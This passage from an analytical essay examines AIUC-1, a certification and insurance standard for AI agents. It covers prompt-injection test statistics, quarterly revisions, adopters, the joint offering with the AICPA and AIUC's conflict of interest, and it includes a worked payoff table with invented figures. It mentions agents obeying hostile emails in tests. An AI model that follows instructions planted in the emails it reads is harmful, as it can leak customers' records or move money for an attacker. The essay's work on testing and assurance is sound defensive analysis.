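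The number of relevant tests also matters. Suppose AIUC runs 2,000 scenarios, and the agent obeys 0.5% of hostile emails, the lowest rate in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported. If all 2,000 scenarios were hostile emails, the tester would expect about ten failures and would almost certainly see at least one. But the scenarios also have to cover invented facts, harmful replies and other risks. If only 200 are hostile emails, the chance of seeing no failures is about 37%. Even with no failures in 200 independent tests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

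If the supplier fixes the agent and the tester resends the same emails, a pass shows mainly that the fix works on those emails. The tester would need new emails to tell whether the agent had improved.

Buyers therefore need to know how many injection attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, what result counted as a pass, and how the agent did when retested with fresh attacks. An agent that obeys one hostile email in a thousand might hold the same certificate as one that obeys one in fifty.

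### Faster rules and their costs

AIUC appeared two years and ten months after Willison named prompt injection. In February 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs took out the first insurance policy based on the standard, according to an analysis of the certification market at fp-redesign-agentcertified.pages.dev. If that date is right, someone had presumably completed an assessment within three years and five months of Willison's post. The earliest compulsory twelve-month report under the proposed SOC 2 criteria would come almost three years after that. However, AIUC-1 binds only suppliers that want the certificate, and Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to want one is that buyers ask for it.

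AIUC-1 could cover the next new attack much sooner. If a researcher described one in February, AIUC could add a test in April, and every certified agent could face it by July. Quarterly tests also catch mistakes in an agent's permissions after about six weeks on average, instead of six months with yearly tests.

The first revision of 2026 modified 26 requirements, roughly half of the standard, according to *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki at ai-era.pages.dev. The second focused on agents' permissions, risks from other companies' software, and the security of MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. The focus on permissions made sense because they determine how much a hijacked agent can do. The July release followed a few months later.

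Quarterly revisions make certificates hard to compare. A supplier certified in January and another certified in July may have passed quite different tests for the same certificate. Because audits are yearly, a buyer choosing among four suppliers might be looking at four versions of the standard. The wiki's own scheme for rating companies counts a certificate only if it matches the latest quarterly version. Zeltser instead advises buyers to ask for evidence from the most recent retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

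Suppliers may also have to repeat work. Suppose each modified requirement takes three hours of checking and new evidence. A revision that modifies 26 requirements would then take 78 hours, and four such revisions a year would take 312 hours. The hypothetical security team in the first section spent only 20 hours a year on its support agent. The extra time is well spent if the changes lead the company to cap refunds or narrow the agent's access. But if they mostly reword old duties, even an up-to-date standard diverts the team's effort into updating documents without changing the agent.

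There is also less time for consultation. The AICPA gave the public about two and a half months to comment on its draft SOC 2 criteria, which would take up nearly all of one AIUC cycle. AIUC draws on a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies, according to KPMG. Those companies know what they want from suppliers, but they are poorly placed to judge what a ten-person supplier can afford. A slow process can also involve few people, though. The first consultation on the next ISO 27002 drew about 32 replies.

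### Adopters and the AICPA's combined offering

Most of the companies that have announced an AIUC-1 certificate sell to businesses. Fieldguide got its certificate in May 2026 and already had an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has an AI capability certified under AIUC-1. In November, BlackLine, which sells software for finance departments, announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to qualify (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Fieldguide and KPMG also claimed to be first in their fields, so certification is probably still uncommon.

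Established audit firms are also involved in AIUC-1. The British standards body BSI checks suppliers' policies, processes and operational controls against the standard, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The AICPA's involvement may matter even more. On 19 October 2026 it announced a joint offering with AIUC, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. The offering is being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027, most of a year before the proposed SOC 2 criteria would apply.

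SOC 2 covers the supplier's general controls, and AIUC-1 adds the limits on a particular agent and how it behaves under attack. Company A from the earlier comparison might still pass the SOC 2 part by showing its auditor a list of employees and a memo, but its agent would then be tested with the hostile emails.

This works only if the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 certificate cover the same system. If the report described the whole support platform and the certificate covered only the version of the agent that answers questions, a hurried buyer could believe that someone had tested the refunds. It also needs to be clear who is responsible for the tests. The AICPA insists that accountants do their own testing whatever tools they use, but AIUC runs AIUC-1's technical tests. A buyer should be able to see whether the accountant examined those results or simply attached them.

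Bramwell reported in October that the AICPA and AIUC call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. AIUC's critics would question whether the review is independent.

### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and considers this the most consequential question about AIUC-1. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, which the rated companies pay for and which were inflated before the 2008 financial crisis. If AIUC fails too many applicants, it loses customers for both its certificates and its insurance.

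D004 calls for suppliers to keep records of their testers' independence. AIUC is independent of the supplier in the ordinary sense, since it didn't build the agent. But it has a stake in the result and may have advised the supplier on how to pass.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives the company a reason not to certify weak agents, because it has to help pay if a certified agent causes a loss. This is a real difference from credit rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated. How much it matters depends on the share of the losses AIUC keeps, because insurers commonly pass part of their risk to other insurers.

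Let F be what AIUC earns in a year from a supplier's fees and premiums, q the yearly chance of an insured loss, L the size of that loss and r the share AIUC bears. Ignoring its other costs, AIUC makes money on a weak agent whenever

F > r × q × L

Suppose it earns $50,000 in fees and $30,000 in premiums, and the agent has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss. These figures are invented.

| AIUC's position | Expected yearly result from certifying the weak agent |
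|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss | Loses $20,000 |
| Bears half | Gains $30,000 |
| Bears a tenth | Gains $70,000 |
| Supplier buys the certificate but no policy | Gains $50,000 |

With these numbers, the founders' argument works only if AIUC keeps more than 80% of the risk, and it fails completely when the supplier buys no insurance. It also leaves out losses that a policy would not cover, such as harm to customers who never find out the agent leaked their records. A few expensive failures would also damage AIUC's reputation, which gives it another reason to be strict, though the rating agencies had the same reason.

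AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance and that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods "can itself become a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1, because one company runs all of its technical tests. If AIUC's scenarios miss a kind of attack, every certified agent may be vulnerable to it.

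### The loss data that would settle it

To judge the founders' reply, an outsider would first need to know how many certified agents AIUC insures and what share of each loss it bears. They would also need a claims record with the date, size and cause of every loss, and the agent's exposure, such as how many outside emails it read and how much money it could move. Exposure matters because a support agent that reads a million emails a year has far more chances to fail than one that reads a thousand.

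The comparison group is harder to find. AIUC would need loss records for similar agents without a certificate, preferably including agents that failed its tests. It might refuse to insure those, and then another insurer would have to supply the data. Self-selection could also distort the comparison, as it could with the Cyber Essentials insurance claims.

It will take a while to learn whether certification reduces losses. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents cause an insured loss each year, and certification halves that rate. A study would need to follow about 1,140 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If ElevenLabs' policy was the first, there are only about ten months of records. An early announcement that certified agents had produced no claims would be weak evidence that certification works. If AIUC had insured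 20 certified agents for all ten months, and certification had no effect on the 4% rate, there would still be about an even chance of no claims.

AIUC could publish useful evidence sooner by comparing each agent's test results with its later incidents, including near misses and losses too small for a claim. If agents that obeyed more hostile emails in the tests also had more incidents in use, the tests would be measuring a real risk. If not, AIUC would need better tests, no matter how often it revised the standard.

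The quickest check can be run without waiting for losses to occur. During its pilot, the AICPA could submit a deliberately flawed support agent under an invented company's name, much as Rahaman and colleagues did with their fake shop, and see whether AIUC issued a certificate.
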